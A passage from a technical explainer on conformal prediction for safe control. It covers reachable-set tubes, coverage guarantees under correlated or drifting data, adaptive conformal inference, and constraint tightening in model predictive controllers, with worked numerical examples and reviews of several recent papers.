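| Distance to the zonotope | 98.2% | 62.1% | 97.0% | 66.7% | 0.00062 |
| Box around the average state | 97.7% | 73.8% | 83.0% | 11.3% | 0.00059 |

The smaller sets lost coverage because they depended on which states the calibration runs visited. A prediction error consists of accumulated noise plus the effect of model error, and only the second part changes with the initial state or controller. If the model is accurate, the bound therefore also holds for other controllers that respect the same input limits. In this test, the bound required a set with about six times the volume, or 1.4 times the width in each of the five dimensions.

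CDDR also tested one-step residuals in place of the whole-path error, which made the final set 11 times larger in volume, or about 1.6 times as wide in each dimension. The one-step version adds a new error region at every step, whereas CDDR adds a single region for the accumulated error, in which opposing residuals have already cancelled. Scaling mattered even more when the noise differed between variables. With a standard deviation of 0.10 in one variable and 0.005 in the others, omitting the scaling increased the volume 554-fold.

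Worst-case methods can be even looser. Huang and colleagues compared CDDR with a method that propagates every linear model consistent with the data and a known noise limit. With independent noise in the five variables, the worst-case method's final sets had 47 million times the volume of CDDR's, or about 34 times the width per dimension. When all five variables received the same noise, they had only 2.6 times the volume. But the worst-case sets contain every path the noise limit permits, while CDDR's sets need to contain only 95% of runs.

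Choosing a different statistical method for the threshold would make less difference. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) shows that scenario optimization, which fits the smallest set around sampled runs after discarding a few, can return the same set as conformal prediction. The guarantee for a single calibration set also adds little volume compared with marginal coverage when data are plentiful. In the CDDR test, it increased the final volume by 27% with 100 calibration runs and by 3% with 5,000.

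For nonlinear systems, CDDR fits a separate linear model to each time step. One test used dynamics with a square-root term, which has infinite slope at zero. No Lipschitz constant therefore exists, and the propagation formula above can't give a finite bound. CDDR's tubes contained 99.96% of runs. A single linear model for all steps produced a final set with 2.8 times the volume of CDDR's, and 67 times the volume when the nonlinear term was five times as strong.

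### Checking and training a controller

A tube can certify a controller if the tube contains no unsafe states. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCORS, a method that uses this test both to check finished controllers and to train new ones.

To check a controller, they fix it and roll a learned dynamics model forward from an initial state, letting the controller choose each input from the predicted state. Because the controller is fixed, each prediction depends only on the initial state. They compare these predictions with 1,000 real runs and calibrate an error bound for each step, using either the union bound or the weights of Cleaveland and colleagues. For the second option, they use 100 of the runs to choose the weights. The target is 90% coverage of the whole run.

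They then draw 2,000 new initial states, construct a tube from each and count the share v whose tubes avoid all unsafe states. The reported lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The square root is Hoeffding's allowance for having sampled only some initial states, and equals 0.03 here. Even if all 2,000 tubes are safe, the bound is only 83%, largely because of the 90% coverage target.

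The proof assumes that the tube has 90% coverage at every initial state, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues guarantee it only on average. This gap does not undermine the approach, because subtraction gives a bound without the stronger assumption. A run is safe if its initial state passes the check and the run stays in its tube, so the probability of a safe run is at least the probability of passing minus the probability of leaving the tube. With 2,000 successes, this lower bound is 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87, where the 0.97 holds with 95% confidence and the 0.10 is an average over calibration sets.

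Training needs an error bound that responds smoothly to changes in the controller, which a sorted list of scores does not provide. Ma and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the interval's width at each state and input, penalising both wide intervals and coverage below the target. The controller's training objective combines three terms:

- the usual reward for the task
- the size and coverage of the predicted intervals
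- a penalty based on the worst safety violation within those intervals.

The safety penalty initially covers a short horizon, which grows by one step when the current horizon appears safe or after a fixed number of training rounds. The dynamics model is trained alongside the controller, and its training gives more weight to errors in variables that affect safety. The interval network has no coverage guarantee, so the final check uses ordinary conformal thresholds.

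Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other safe reinforcement learning methods in seven simulated settings. These were balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane, flying a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional quadrotor past obstacles, driving a car to a goal, making the HalfCheetah robot run, and repeating the two-dimensional quadrotor task with a nonlinear distance limit. In the cart task, none of the other methods had a useful safety bound beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS kept one for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds.

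Verified safety can be misleading on its own. On the quadrotors with linear limits, two other methods had safety guarantees comparable to those of ReCORS because their drones had learned to stay almost in place, which earns almost no reward. The ReCORS drones flew towards the goal. In other tasks, including HalfCheetah, some methods earned more reward than ReCORS but had much weaker safety bounds.

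The union bound and the weighted run score gave nearly the same verified safety in most settings, and the union bound did better on the two-dimensional quadrotor. Ma and colleagues explain that errors in their trained systems were similar at every step, which made the best weights almost uniform. Uniform weights alone would not make the methods agree, because over 50 steps the union bound uses a 99.8% quantile at each step, while the run score uses a single 90% quantile for the whole run. The error distributions must also have had short tails, or the misses must have been spread across different runs. The comparison is coarse, since a wide tube and a narrow one count equally if both avoid the unsafe states.

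## What remains of the guarantee when data are correlated or the system drifts?

Data from a moving machine are rarely exchangeable. Successive errors are correlated, and the machine and its surroundings change as tyres wear, loads get heavier, or the route moves from carpet to tile. Correlation alone reduces average coverage only slightly if the log is long enough, but drift can eliminate nearly all of it. Every remedy for drift needs information that the calibration set doesn't contain.

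### Correlated errors from a steady system

If the floor, the load and the controller stay the same, the errors are correlated but stationary, meaning that the errors in a stretch of a given length have the same joint distribution whenever the stretch begins. The loss of coverage then depends on how quickly the dependence between errors fades as the time between them grows.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the robot whose errors have σ = 1 cm on carpet and 3 cm on tile, the distance between the two error distributions is 0.48, because an error under 1.57 cm has a probability of 88% on carpet and 40% on tile, and no other event's probability differs more between the floors. The mixing coefficient β(τ) is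 the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the past and everything after a gap of τ steps, and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. A process is β-mixing, or weakly dependent, if β(τ) falls to zero as the gap grows.

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) proved in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* that unmodified split conformal prediction keeps approximately its usual coverage on stationary β-mixing data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, coverage falls by at most about √(τ/K), where τ is the number of steps over which dependence lasts and K is the number of calibration errors. With 1,000 calibration errors and dependence over ten steps, the bound allows coverage to fall from a 90% target to 80%, which would double the miss rate.

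Losses in practice are usually much smaller. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explained why with a sharper bound. For a model that engineers trained on separate data and that uses only the current state and input, coverage is at least

1 − α − τ/(K+1) − 2β(τ),

for whichever gap τ makes the loss smallest. The proof deletes a block of τ errors, which leaves two almost independent pieces of the log. Swapping the pieces hardly changes their joint distribution, at a cost of at most 2β(τ), and it puts an old error in the new error's place. Restoring the deleted errors can then shift the relevant rank by at most τ out of K+1.

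If errors more than ten steps apart are independent, β(10) is zero, and coverage with 1,000 calibration errors falls by at most one percentage point. If dependence fades more slowly, say β(τ) = 0.9^τ, the bound for 1,000 errors is smallest at a gap of 51 steps, where it is six points. With 10,000 errors, the smallest bound is 0.8 points. Barber and Pananjady also constructed series for which the loss in coverage is at least (1 − α)/4 times their bound, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor for this class of data. A model trained on an earlier part of the same run needs a further allowance, because the first calibration errors depend on the training data.

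Correlation does more harm to the spread of coverage than to its average. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, studied the fraction of outcomes that one fixed interval rule covers over the m steps after calibration. Its standard error is approximately

s·√(1/K + 1/m), with s² = Σₕ Cov(I₀, Iₕ),

where Iₜ is 1 if the error at step t lies below the true 1 − α quantile and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all time differences h, positive and negative. For independent errors, s² is just α(1 − α). When misses come in clusters, the other covariances are positive and s grows.

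In two simulated processes whose volatility rises and falls, the spread was 1.40 and 1.97 times the spread for independent errors. At a factor of 1.97, a correlated log is about as informative as a quarter as many independent errors. Tests of the intervals that ignored the correlation should have raised false alarms 5% of the time, but raised them 16% and 32% of the time.

In some systems, the correlations between errors decay so slowly that their sum is infinite. Zhai and colleagues simulated an extreme case with about a million calibration errors and as many test steps. With a 90% target, the middle 95% of observed coverages still ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%. The researchers' theory covers some processes that aren't mixing, but it requires stationarity.

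All these results concern coverage averaged over states. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) addresses coverage conditional on the system's recent behavior, but proves it for β-mixing data only as the length of the record goes to infinity.

### Calibrating in the long-run regime

Engineers can also avoid correlated calibration data by sampling states independently. Invariant-measure conformal prediction, a method from Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues, relies on a distribution μ over states that the dynamics preserve, so if the current state has distribution μ, the next one does too. Many stable systems settle into such a distribution. The engineer draws states independently from μ, observes one successor of each and computes the ordinary conformal threshold. If a run also starts from μ, every later state has that distribution, so coverage is at least 1 − α at any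 fixed step.

The one-step guarantee now applies at every step of the run, so propagating the one-step threshold over k steps with the Lipschitz formula gives joint coverage of at least 1 − kα.

An invariant distribution exists under mild conditions, for instance when the state space is compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. Sampling from it is harder. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues approximated it by running a long simulation and discarding the beginning. Their test system has an angle that turns by a fixed amount at every step and a second variable that decays towards zero. Whenever the angle enters a particular 2.2% of the circle, the second variable receives a kick of 3. The model is linear and can't predict such a brief kick. The coverage target was 97.5%.

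| Calibration data | Coverage | Standard deviation across repetitions | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states, long-run regime | 97.5% | 0.2 points | 0.125 |
| Independent states, away from the kick | 95.4% | 0.2 points | 0.020 |
| Consecutive states, long-run regime | 92.5% | 7.1 points | 0.813 |
| Consecutive states, start-up phase | 81.5% | 13.7 points | 0.017 |

The matched calibration met its target exactly, even though its interval radius of 0.125 is far too small to cover a kick of 3 and the interval misses nearly every kick. This is possible because the target allows misses on 2.5% of steps, and kicks take up only 2.2%. A controller that must survive the kicks therefore needs a stricter target.

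The same effect explains much of the difference in a second comparison. Over five steps, the propagated tube had an average radius of 0.39 and contained 89.1% of runs, while a tube based on each run's largest error had a radius of 3.01 and contained 97.5%. About 11% of five-step runs include a kick, and these account for nearly all the runs that left the smaller tube. The tubes were also designed for different coverage levels, with only 1 − 5 × 0.025 = 87.5% guaranteed for the propagated tube.

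A robot that has just started from rest or swerved around an obstacle is not in its long-run regime, so the guarantee does not cover it. The definition of total variation gives a rough bound on the loss. Coverage at step k is at least 1 − α minus the total variation distance between the state's distribution at that step and μ. If that distance starts near 1 and shrinks by 10% per step, the loss could be as much as 35 percentage points after ten steps and one point after 44. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues leave open how to handle such transients. They also note that a new control policy can change the long-run regime and so invalidate the old calibration.

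### Reweighting when only the inputs shift

Suppose the robot's calibration data come half from carpet and half from tile, but its new job is 90% on tile. The errors on each floor are the same as before, but the mix of floors has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. The old 90% interval of ± 3.85 cm now covers about 82% of outcomes, because it covers only 80% on tile.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by counting each calibration error in proportion to how much more common its conditions have become. Let z stand for a state and input together, and let w(z) be the density of z in use divided by its density in the calibration data. Calibration error i gets the weight

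pᵢ = w(zᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(zⱼ) + w(z)),

where z is the new state and input. The threshold C is the smallest score such that the weights of all scores up to C add up to at least 1 − α. The remaining weight, w(z) divided by the same sum, belongs to the unknown new error and counts as infinite. With independent transitions and the correct ratio, coverage is again at least 1 − α.

For the robot, errors on tile get weight w = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and errors on carpet get 0.2. With plenty of data, the threshold C rises to 4.78 cm and coverage returns to 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a shift towards easy conditions lowers the threshold instead.

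Unequal weights reduce the amount of usable data. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of errors is (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ², which turns 1,000 errors into about 610 in this example. An unfamiliar input can also make the interval infinite. If 99 calibration errors have weights averaging 1 and the target is 90%, this happens whenever the new input is more than 11 times as common in use as in calibration. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that the uncertainty in the coverage of one particular calibration set depends on how much this ratio varies and on its average over the inputs where it is largest, rather than on its maximum.

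The ratio of the new input density to the calibration input density is usually unknown, but engineers can estimate it without observing outcomes under the new conditions. They train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives input z a probability p̂ of being new, then p̂/(1 − p̂) estimates the ratio up to a constant factor, which cancels in the weights.

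Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift in two of the five inputs and a 90% coverage target. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either of two classifiers. The more flexible classifier, a random forest, sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which would have made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99.

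The test was easy because it had five inputs and a known form of shift. A bigger obstacle in control is the assumption that the distribution of outcomes for given inputs stays the same. A heavier pallet changes what the same command does from the same state. Reweighting the inputs can correct for this only if the load is itself an input to the model and the calibration data include similar loads. Tyre wear causes the same problem.

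### Fixed weights for recent or nearby errors

When the relationship between inputs and outcomes drifts, the most recent errors are usually the best guide. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the engineer fix a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration error in advance, such as 0.99 raised to the power of its age in steps. Weights could equally decrease with distance from the robot's present location. The new error gets weight 1 and again counts as infinite. After dividing every weight by 1 + Σ wⱼ, so that they add up to one, coverage is at least

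1 − α − Σᵢ wᵢ·d_TV(i).

Here d_TV(i) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the errors and their joint distribution after swapping the new transition with transition i. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds. With equal weights, the formula also bounds how much coverage ordinary split conformal prediction can lose to drift.

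For independent transitions, each distance is at most twice the distance between the old and new transitions' distributions. If the distance between distributions grows by at most ε per step of age and the weights are powers of ρ, the coverage loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is two percentage points. If the system instead changed suddenly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ, which for the same ρ is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

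A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old errors faster but leaves a smaller effective sample. The infinite error has a weight of at least 1 − ρ however long the log is, so ρ = 0.99 always gives an infinite interval at a 99.9% target.

The engineer can rarely calculate the loss term because it depends on whole distributions, and the log contains only one error from each past moment and none from the moment being predicted. Estimating ε from the log would also require assuming that future drift resembles past drift. Barber and colleagues accept this and argue that qualitative knowledge, such as knowing that change is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights. This gives the engineer a sound reason to favour recent errors, but seldom a number to cite in a safety case.

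They tested the weights in simulations of 2,000 time points each and on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, all with a 90% target. One version used powers of 0.99 to weight the calibration errors alone. Another also used them to fit the model, so that the model itself followed the drift. (The tests used full conformal prediction with linear models.)

| Data | No weights: coverage, width | Weighted errors: coverage, width | Weighted errors and model: coverage, width |
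|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no change | 90.0%, 3.31 | 90.7%, 3.39 | 90.7%, 3.42 |
| Two sudden changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Weighting the errors recovered most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Also updating the model raised coverage slightly further and made the intervals narrower than those of the unweighted method. Where engineers can refit a dynamics model during operation, refitting helps more than a more sophisticated way of computing the quantile. When the researchers shuffled the electricity data, all three methods had coverage near 90%, which confirms that the shortfall came from changes over time.

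### Allowing for every shift within a stated distance

An engineer can also set a limit on the shift before deployment and build an interval that is valid for every distribution within that limit. If the new error distribution is within total variation distance ε of the calibration distribution, coverage can fall by at most ε. Calibrating at the level 1 − α + ε therefore keeps coverage at or above 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the engineer uses the 95% threshold, which requires at least 19 calibration errors. Once ε reaches α, the interval is infinite.

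The choice of distance measure matters as much as the size of the shift. When the share of the robot's work done on tile rises from 50% to 90%, the error distribution shifts by 0.19 in total variation. This is more than α, so this method returns an infinite interval. Total variation measures how much probability moved but not where it went, so the method has to allow for all of it moving to arbitrarily large errors.

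A limit on the density ratio is more informative here. If no condition becomes more than B times as common, the miss rate grows at most B-fold, so calibrating at 1 − α/B keeps it at or below α. With B = 1.8, the threshold is 4.78 cm, the same as with exact weights, because nearly all the misses occur on tile. An engineer who knows the machine may be able to set a third kind of limit. If wear can change any error by at most r, the engineer adds r to C.

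In 2020, Cauchois and colleagues developed intervals that are robust to distribution shifts measured by f-divergences, a broad family of distances between distributions that includes total variation. For all such methods, the engineer must supply the radius, which is the largest shift the intervals are designed to cover. The engineer can estimate a radius from several past days of data, but this doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's shift will stay within it.

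### Adjusting the level after every miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no description of the shift. It needs to observe whether each interval contained its outcome. The rule replaces α by a level α(t) that changes over time:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, every miss lowers the level by 0.045 and widens the next interval, while every hit raises the level by 0.005.

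In the running example, with 19 calibration errors and α(1) = 0.1, C starts at 0.10. After one miss, the level falls to 0.055 and C rises to 0.14, the largest recorded error. After a second miss in a row, the level falls to 0.010, which is too low for a finite interval with 19 errors, so the next eight intervals are infinite.

The long-run bound follows from adding up the updates over T steps. Everything between the first and last level cancels, which leaves

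(average of err(t)) − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

When the level is at or below 0, the interval is infinite, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. When it is at or above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the level falls. Each update moves the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level starts at 0.1, the absolute value of the numerator is at most 0.95, and the average error is within 0.95/(0.05T) = 19/T of 0.1, or within 0.019 after 1,000 steps.

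The bound is tighter for too many misses, which is the side that matters for safety. The level never falls below −0.045, so the number of misses in the first T steps exceeds 0.1T by at most (0.1 + 0.045)/0.05 = 2.9. The figure of 19 is larger because it also covers the case of too few misses.

This argument makes no assumption about the data, the model or the errors, so it doesn't guarantee that the intervals are useful. If a wheel breaks and every error becomes larger than any in the calibration set, every finite interval misses. ACI then settles into a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one miss, which gives exactly 90% coverage but no information about the robot. Adding new errors to the calibration set as they arrive solves this particular problem.

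The bound also doesn't prevent clusters of misses. If the robot's first 80 intervals all contain their outcomes, the level climbs to 0.5, and the interval then covers only about half of the calibration errors. Twelve misses in a row can follow before the interval becomes infinite. Twelve misses in 92 steps still satisfy the bound, even if they all happen while the robot passes the pillar. A smaller γ keeps the level steadier but makes it respond more slowly, and at γ = 0.005 the general bound is 181/T.

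When a planner looks H steps ahead, the outcome for each interval arrives only H steps after the interval is issued. If the rule updates the level as outcomes arrive, the possible excess of misses grows from 2.9 to 2 + 0.9H, or 6.5 for intervals five steps ahead. The delay also slows recovery. After a sudden change that makes every finite interval miss, one-step ACI with ample calibration data has three misses and then eight infinite intervals. With a five-step delay, it has seven misses and then 48 infinite intervals, because delayed reports of misses keep lowering the level after the intervals have become infinite.

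## How does a predictive controller use the intervals to keep constraints?

To allow for prediction errors, a model predictive controller plans against stricter limits than the real ones. Control engineers call this constraint tightening.

In the running example, the drift follows the model 1.2x + u and must not exceed 2.0. The propagated error bound rises from 0.15 at step one to 1.116 at step five. The planner subtracts each step's bound from 2.0, which gives limits of 1.85, 1.67, 1.454, 1.195 and 0.884. As long as every one-step residual is at most 0.15, any plan that respects these limits keeps the real drift at or below 2.0.

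The fifth limit is less than half the real one, and the limits tighten further over longer horizons. If the drift also had to stay above −2.0, no permitted value would remain at step eight, where the error bound is 2.47. Similarly, in the building controller of Xu and colleagues, longer horizons could leave no temperature that satisfied the tightened limits, although training the model on multi-step predictions helped.

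### Planning the corrections

The limits above are so strict because the plan consists of five inputs fixed in advance, so the calculation lets every error grow by a fifth per step without correction. The controller will measure the drift at every step, and the plan can account for this by including a rule for corrections.

Let z be the predicted drift and v the planned input. Instead of v, the controller applies

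u = v − 0.7(x − z).

The system multiplies any deviation from the plan by 1.2, and the correction subtracts 0.7 times the deviation, so half of the deviation remains. The error bound follows E(h+1) = 0.5E(h) + 0.15.

| Steps ahead | Error bound, fixed inputs | Limit for the plan | Error bound, with corrections | Limit for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 1.850 | 0.150 | 1.850 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 1.670 | 0.225 | 1.775 |
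| 3 | 0.546 | 1.454 | 0.263 | 1.737 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 1.195 | 0.281 | 1.719 |
| 5 | 1.116 | 0.884 | 0.291 | 1.709 |

Planning the feedback can matter as much as measuring the error well. With corrections, the error bound levels off at 0.3, so the limit on the prediction stays at or above 1.7 at every horizon. With fixed inputs, the limit was only 1.48 at step five, even with the much tighter bounds from calibrating each horizon separately.

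Corrections use up some of the available input. Suppose the motor accepts inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Corrections may need up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in either direction, which leaves ±0.29 for the plan. Holding the drift at 1.7 takes an input of −0.34, which is outside that range. The highest drift the plan can hold is 1.45.

### Tightened limits in a reference generator

Chee, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Robustification of Model-based Controllers using Conformal Prediction*, developed an early design for learned models. At every step, their method scores the model's latest one-step prediction and keeps the 150 most recent scores. A weighted conformal threshold then gives an interval half-width for each state variable. Collecting these half-widths in a vector e, a limit of the form aᵀx ≤ b becomes aᵀx ≤ b − |a|ᵀe. (The formula in the paper omits the absolute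 values, which would loosen a lower limit instead of tightening it.)

A separate planner, the reference generator, computes a path within the tightened limits and passes it to the existing controller, which only has to follow it. The generator plans further ahead than the controller and runs less often to save computing time.

Chee and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole while moving to commanded positions. The simulated cart weighed 1.5 kg, the physics model assumed 1 kg, and a neural network learned the remaining dynamics. The generator planned 100 steps ahead and the controller 25. In 30 runs with different noise, the generator always found a plan. When Chee and colleagues put the limits directly in the controller instead, it stayed feasible in 25 of 30 runs with the original limits and in only 2 of 30 with the tightened ones.

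They attribute the difference to the generator's longer horizon, which gives it more time to steer away from a limit. But they didn't test a controller with the same horizon, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of looking further ahead from the effect of taking the limits out of the controller.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Its proof uses the one-step threshold to bound the error at every step of the horizon, although predictions after the first start from predicted states. In the running example, this would mean allowing for an error of 0.15 at step five, where the error may reach 1.116. Chee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't propagate uncertainty over the horizon. Doing so would make plans harder to find, and they rely on the controller to follow the reference closely. They also doubled the tightening by hand in the cart-pole test, so the margin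 did not come from the conformal calculation alone.

Even if the one-step threshold did bound later errors, the safety guarantee would be weak because the miscoverage levels add up over the horizon. In a second test, a simulated quadrotor flew around a cylinder with α = 0.02 and a control horizon of 50 steps. The proof sums α over the horizon, which gives 50 × 0.02 = 1 and leaves no guaranteed probability of safety. A smaller α wouldn't help much. With 150 scores, the interval is infinite for any α below 1/151, so the best possible guarantee over 50 steps is about 67%, before any loss from drift. Chee and colleagues call their theorem an open-loop result because it covers applying the planned inputs unchanged, not tracking the reference with feedback.

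### CP-SLS-MPC: planning the path, feedback and error bounds together

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) combines conformal error bounds with system level synthesis (SLS), a method for planning feedback. Its controller, CP-SLS-MPC, is meant to let a robot cross areas where its model has no training data.

In CP-SLS-MPC, a second neural network predicts a covariance matrix Σ for the model's error at each planned state and input. For each planned point, the method scores every calibration residual by its Mahalanobis distance under that point's Σ. It weights each score by ρ^d, where ρ is at most 1 and d is the distance from the planned point to the state and input at which the residual occurred. A threshold computed from the weighted scores sets the size of an ellipsoid around the prediction. Each planned point therefore gets its own threshold, whereas LUCCa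 computes one factor for each region of states and inputs.

Multiplying Σ by a constant doesn't change the ellipsoid, because every score, and hence the threshold, changes in inverse proportion. The network therefore determines the ellipsoid's shape and tilt, while the distance weights have to enlarge it where errors are larger. In the car tests below, the weights can enlarge it only a little, because speed, turn rate and acceleration each span 20 units in the data and ρ is 0.97. A residual from 10 units away still has 74% of the weight of one from the planned point. With 10,000 calibration points, the interval would become infinite only about 138 units from the data.

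SLS plans the feedback by choosing how the robot will respond to each possible error. Suppose a residual pushes the drift in the running example 0.15 off course. The plan might leave 0.075 of this after one step and 0.0375 after two, which takes corrections of −0.105 and −0.0525. The fixed rule above gives the same numbers, but SLS can vary the response with both the step at which the error arises and the number of steps since then. SLS tightens the constraint at each step by the sum of what remains of all earlier errors.

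Linearising the model makes the remaining errors depend linearly on the planned corrections, which makes the optimisation manageable. The planner can correct strongly beside an obstacle and use less effort elsewhere. It can also choose a route where the ellipsoids are smaller.

The coverage theorem allows the following probability of a miss at step k:

σₖ = αₖ + 2 Σᵢ w̃ᵢ·d_TV(i, k) + γₖ.

The first term is the chosen miscoverage level. The second is the loss from using residuals recorded away from the planned point. Here w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration residual i, and d_TV(i, k) is the total variation distance between its score distribution and the one at the planned point. The third term allows for the real state being elsewhere in the reachable tube, and it grows with the tube's longest axis. All T errors stay within their ellipsoids with probability at least 1 − Σₖσₖ.

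The tests used a 15-step horizon and αₖ = 0.1/15, which would give a 90% guarantee if the other two terms were zero. But if the weighted average of the total variation distances is 0.01, the second term adds 0.02 per step, and the guarantee falls to 60%. The size of this term can't be determined from the data, so Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the distance between score distributions grows at most in proportion to the distance between points. This is reasonable for a noisy system that changes gradually, but their dynamics are deterministic. The error at a given state and input is therefore one fixed number, and two different fixed numbers have a total variation distance of 1 however close the points are.

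### Tests beyond the training data

In the main car test, the training data came from two separate strips of ground, one containing the start and the other the goal. Between the strips, an unmodelled force steered the car towards an obstacle, and slipping changed its speed. Srinivasan and colleagues compared their method with plain MPC, which ignores model error, and with a version that uses balls instead of learned ellipsoids. Each entry below covers ten simulated runs.

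| Test | Plain MPC: failures, time per step | Ball: failures, time per step | Ellipsoid: failures, time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car within the training data | 0, 53 ms | 0, 127 ms | 0, 127 ms |
| Car between separate strips | 2, 54 ms | 1, 131 ms | 0, 130 ms |
| Quadcopter near an obstacle | 6, 63 ms | – | 2, 222 ms |

The car results are in the expected direction, and the ellipsoid version also kept the largest average distance from the obstacle. But with only ten runs, the difference in failures could be due to chance. If plain MPC and the ellipsoid version were equally reliable and the runs were independent, both failures would occur under plain MPC about a quarter of the time. For the quadcopter, the corresponding probability is 8%.

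The quadcopter had to fly past a sphere of radius 0.8 m. The training data did not cover a 0.2 m shell around the sphere, where an extra force pulled the quadcopter downwards. It succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 for plain MPC, and one of its two failures was a numerical problem without a collision. There are no results for the ball version, so we can't tell whether the learned ellipsoids were necessary. The times were measured on a laptop. The quadcopter model works in steps of 50 ms, so a planner that needs 222 ms is more than four times too slow to run at every step.

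In another car test, prediction errors fell outside the ellipsoids when the car first left the area covered by its training data. They returned inside as the controller added newly observed errors to the calibration set. This happened faster with 2,250 initial calibration points than with 4,250, because new errors then made up a larger share of the set. Avoiding unfamiliar areas works better where a detour exists. When the controller penalized straying from the calibration data, the car took a longer route and its average prediction error fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

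The software also leaves out parts of the theory. It ignores the error from linearising the model, which Srinivasan and colleagues found to be small in practice. It runs only one round of optimisation per step rather than iterating until the plan converges, and it penalises plans that end away from the goal set but doesn't require them to end inside it. As a result, the safety theorem doesn't strictly apply to the controller used in the tests, and the planner isn't guaranteed to find a permitted plan at the next step.

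### A safe plan at every later step

A controller is recursively feasible if having a permitted plan now ensures that it will have one at every later step. Constraint tightening alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the robot in the running example has a drift of 1.85, plans with fixed inputs and can't apply an input below −0.5. Five steps of full braking give predictions of 1.72, 1.564, 1.377, 1.152 and 0.883, which just satisfy the tightened limits. The robot applies the first input, but a residual of 0.15 takes it to 1.87 instead of 1.72. Full braking now gives a fifth prediction of 0.932, above the limit of 0.884, so no permitted plan exists, even though the drift is below 2.0 and the residual was within its bound.

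The first four predictions of the new plan are still within their limits. The residual of 0.15 raises the next prediction by at most 1.2 × 0.15 = 0.18, and the limit for that state rises by the same amount, from 1.67 to 1.85, because the state is now one step away instead of two. The later limits loosen in the same way. Only the newly added last step may exceed its limit.

The usual solution is a terminal set, a set of final states from which the controller can always extend the plan. Requiring a last prediction of 0.63 or less is enough here. If a residual of up to 0.15 disturbs such a plan, one more step of full braking brings the new last prediction back to 0.63. The stricter rule rejects the start at 1.85 and accepts only starts up to about 1.75. From a higher start, a run of bad residuals could push the drift past 2.0 despite full braking.

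This argument holds only while every residual stays within its bound, and a conformal bound allows some misses. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, avoid this difficulty by starting each plan from the state the previous plan predicted, not from the measured state. The measured state affects the plan's objective function and also the corrections, which follow a fixed rule like the one above. Because the planned states never depend directly on the disturbance, even a very large disturbance can't make the planning problem infeasible, though it can still push the real system past a limit.

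The proof constructs a new plan by dropping the first step of the old one and adding a step that keeps the final state inside a terminal set. It requires a linear system with known dynamics and disturbances whose distribution doesn't depend on the state or input. A learned model's errors usually depend on both, so the result does not apply directly.

### How risk adds up over replanning

A guarantee for one plan gives little assurance about a long mission, because the controller replans at every step and each new plan adds some risk. Srinivasan and colleagues bound the total risk with a union bound, which adds up the miscoverage of the steps the robot executes. With a miscoverage of 0.1/15 per step, the guaranteed probability is 90% after 15 steps and zero after 150, or 7.5 seconds of quadcopter flight, even without the loss terms. A robot that takes ten steps per second for an hour would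 need a miscoverage of 0.1/36,000 per step to keep a 90% guarantee, which requires about 360,000 calibration errors. The union bound is pessimistic, and a miss causes a violation only when the robot is close to a limit. But replanning can also take the robot to states that the calibration data don't represent.

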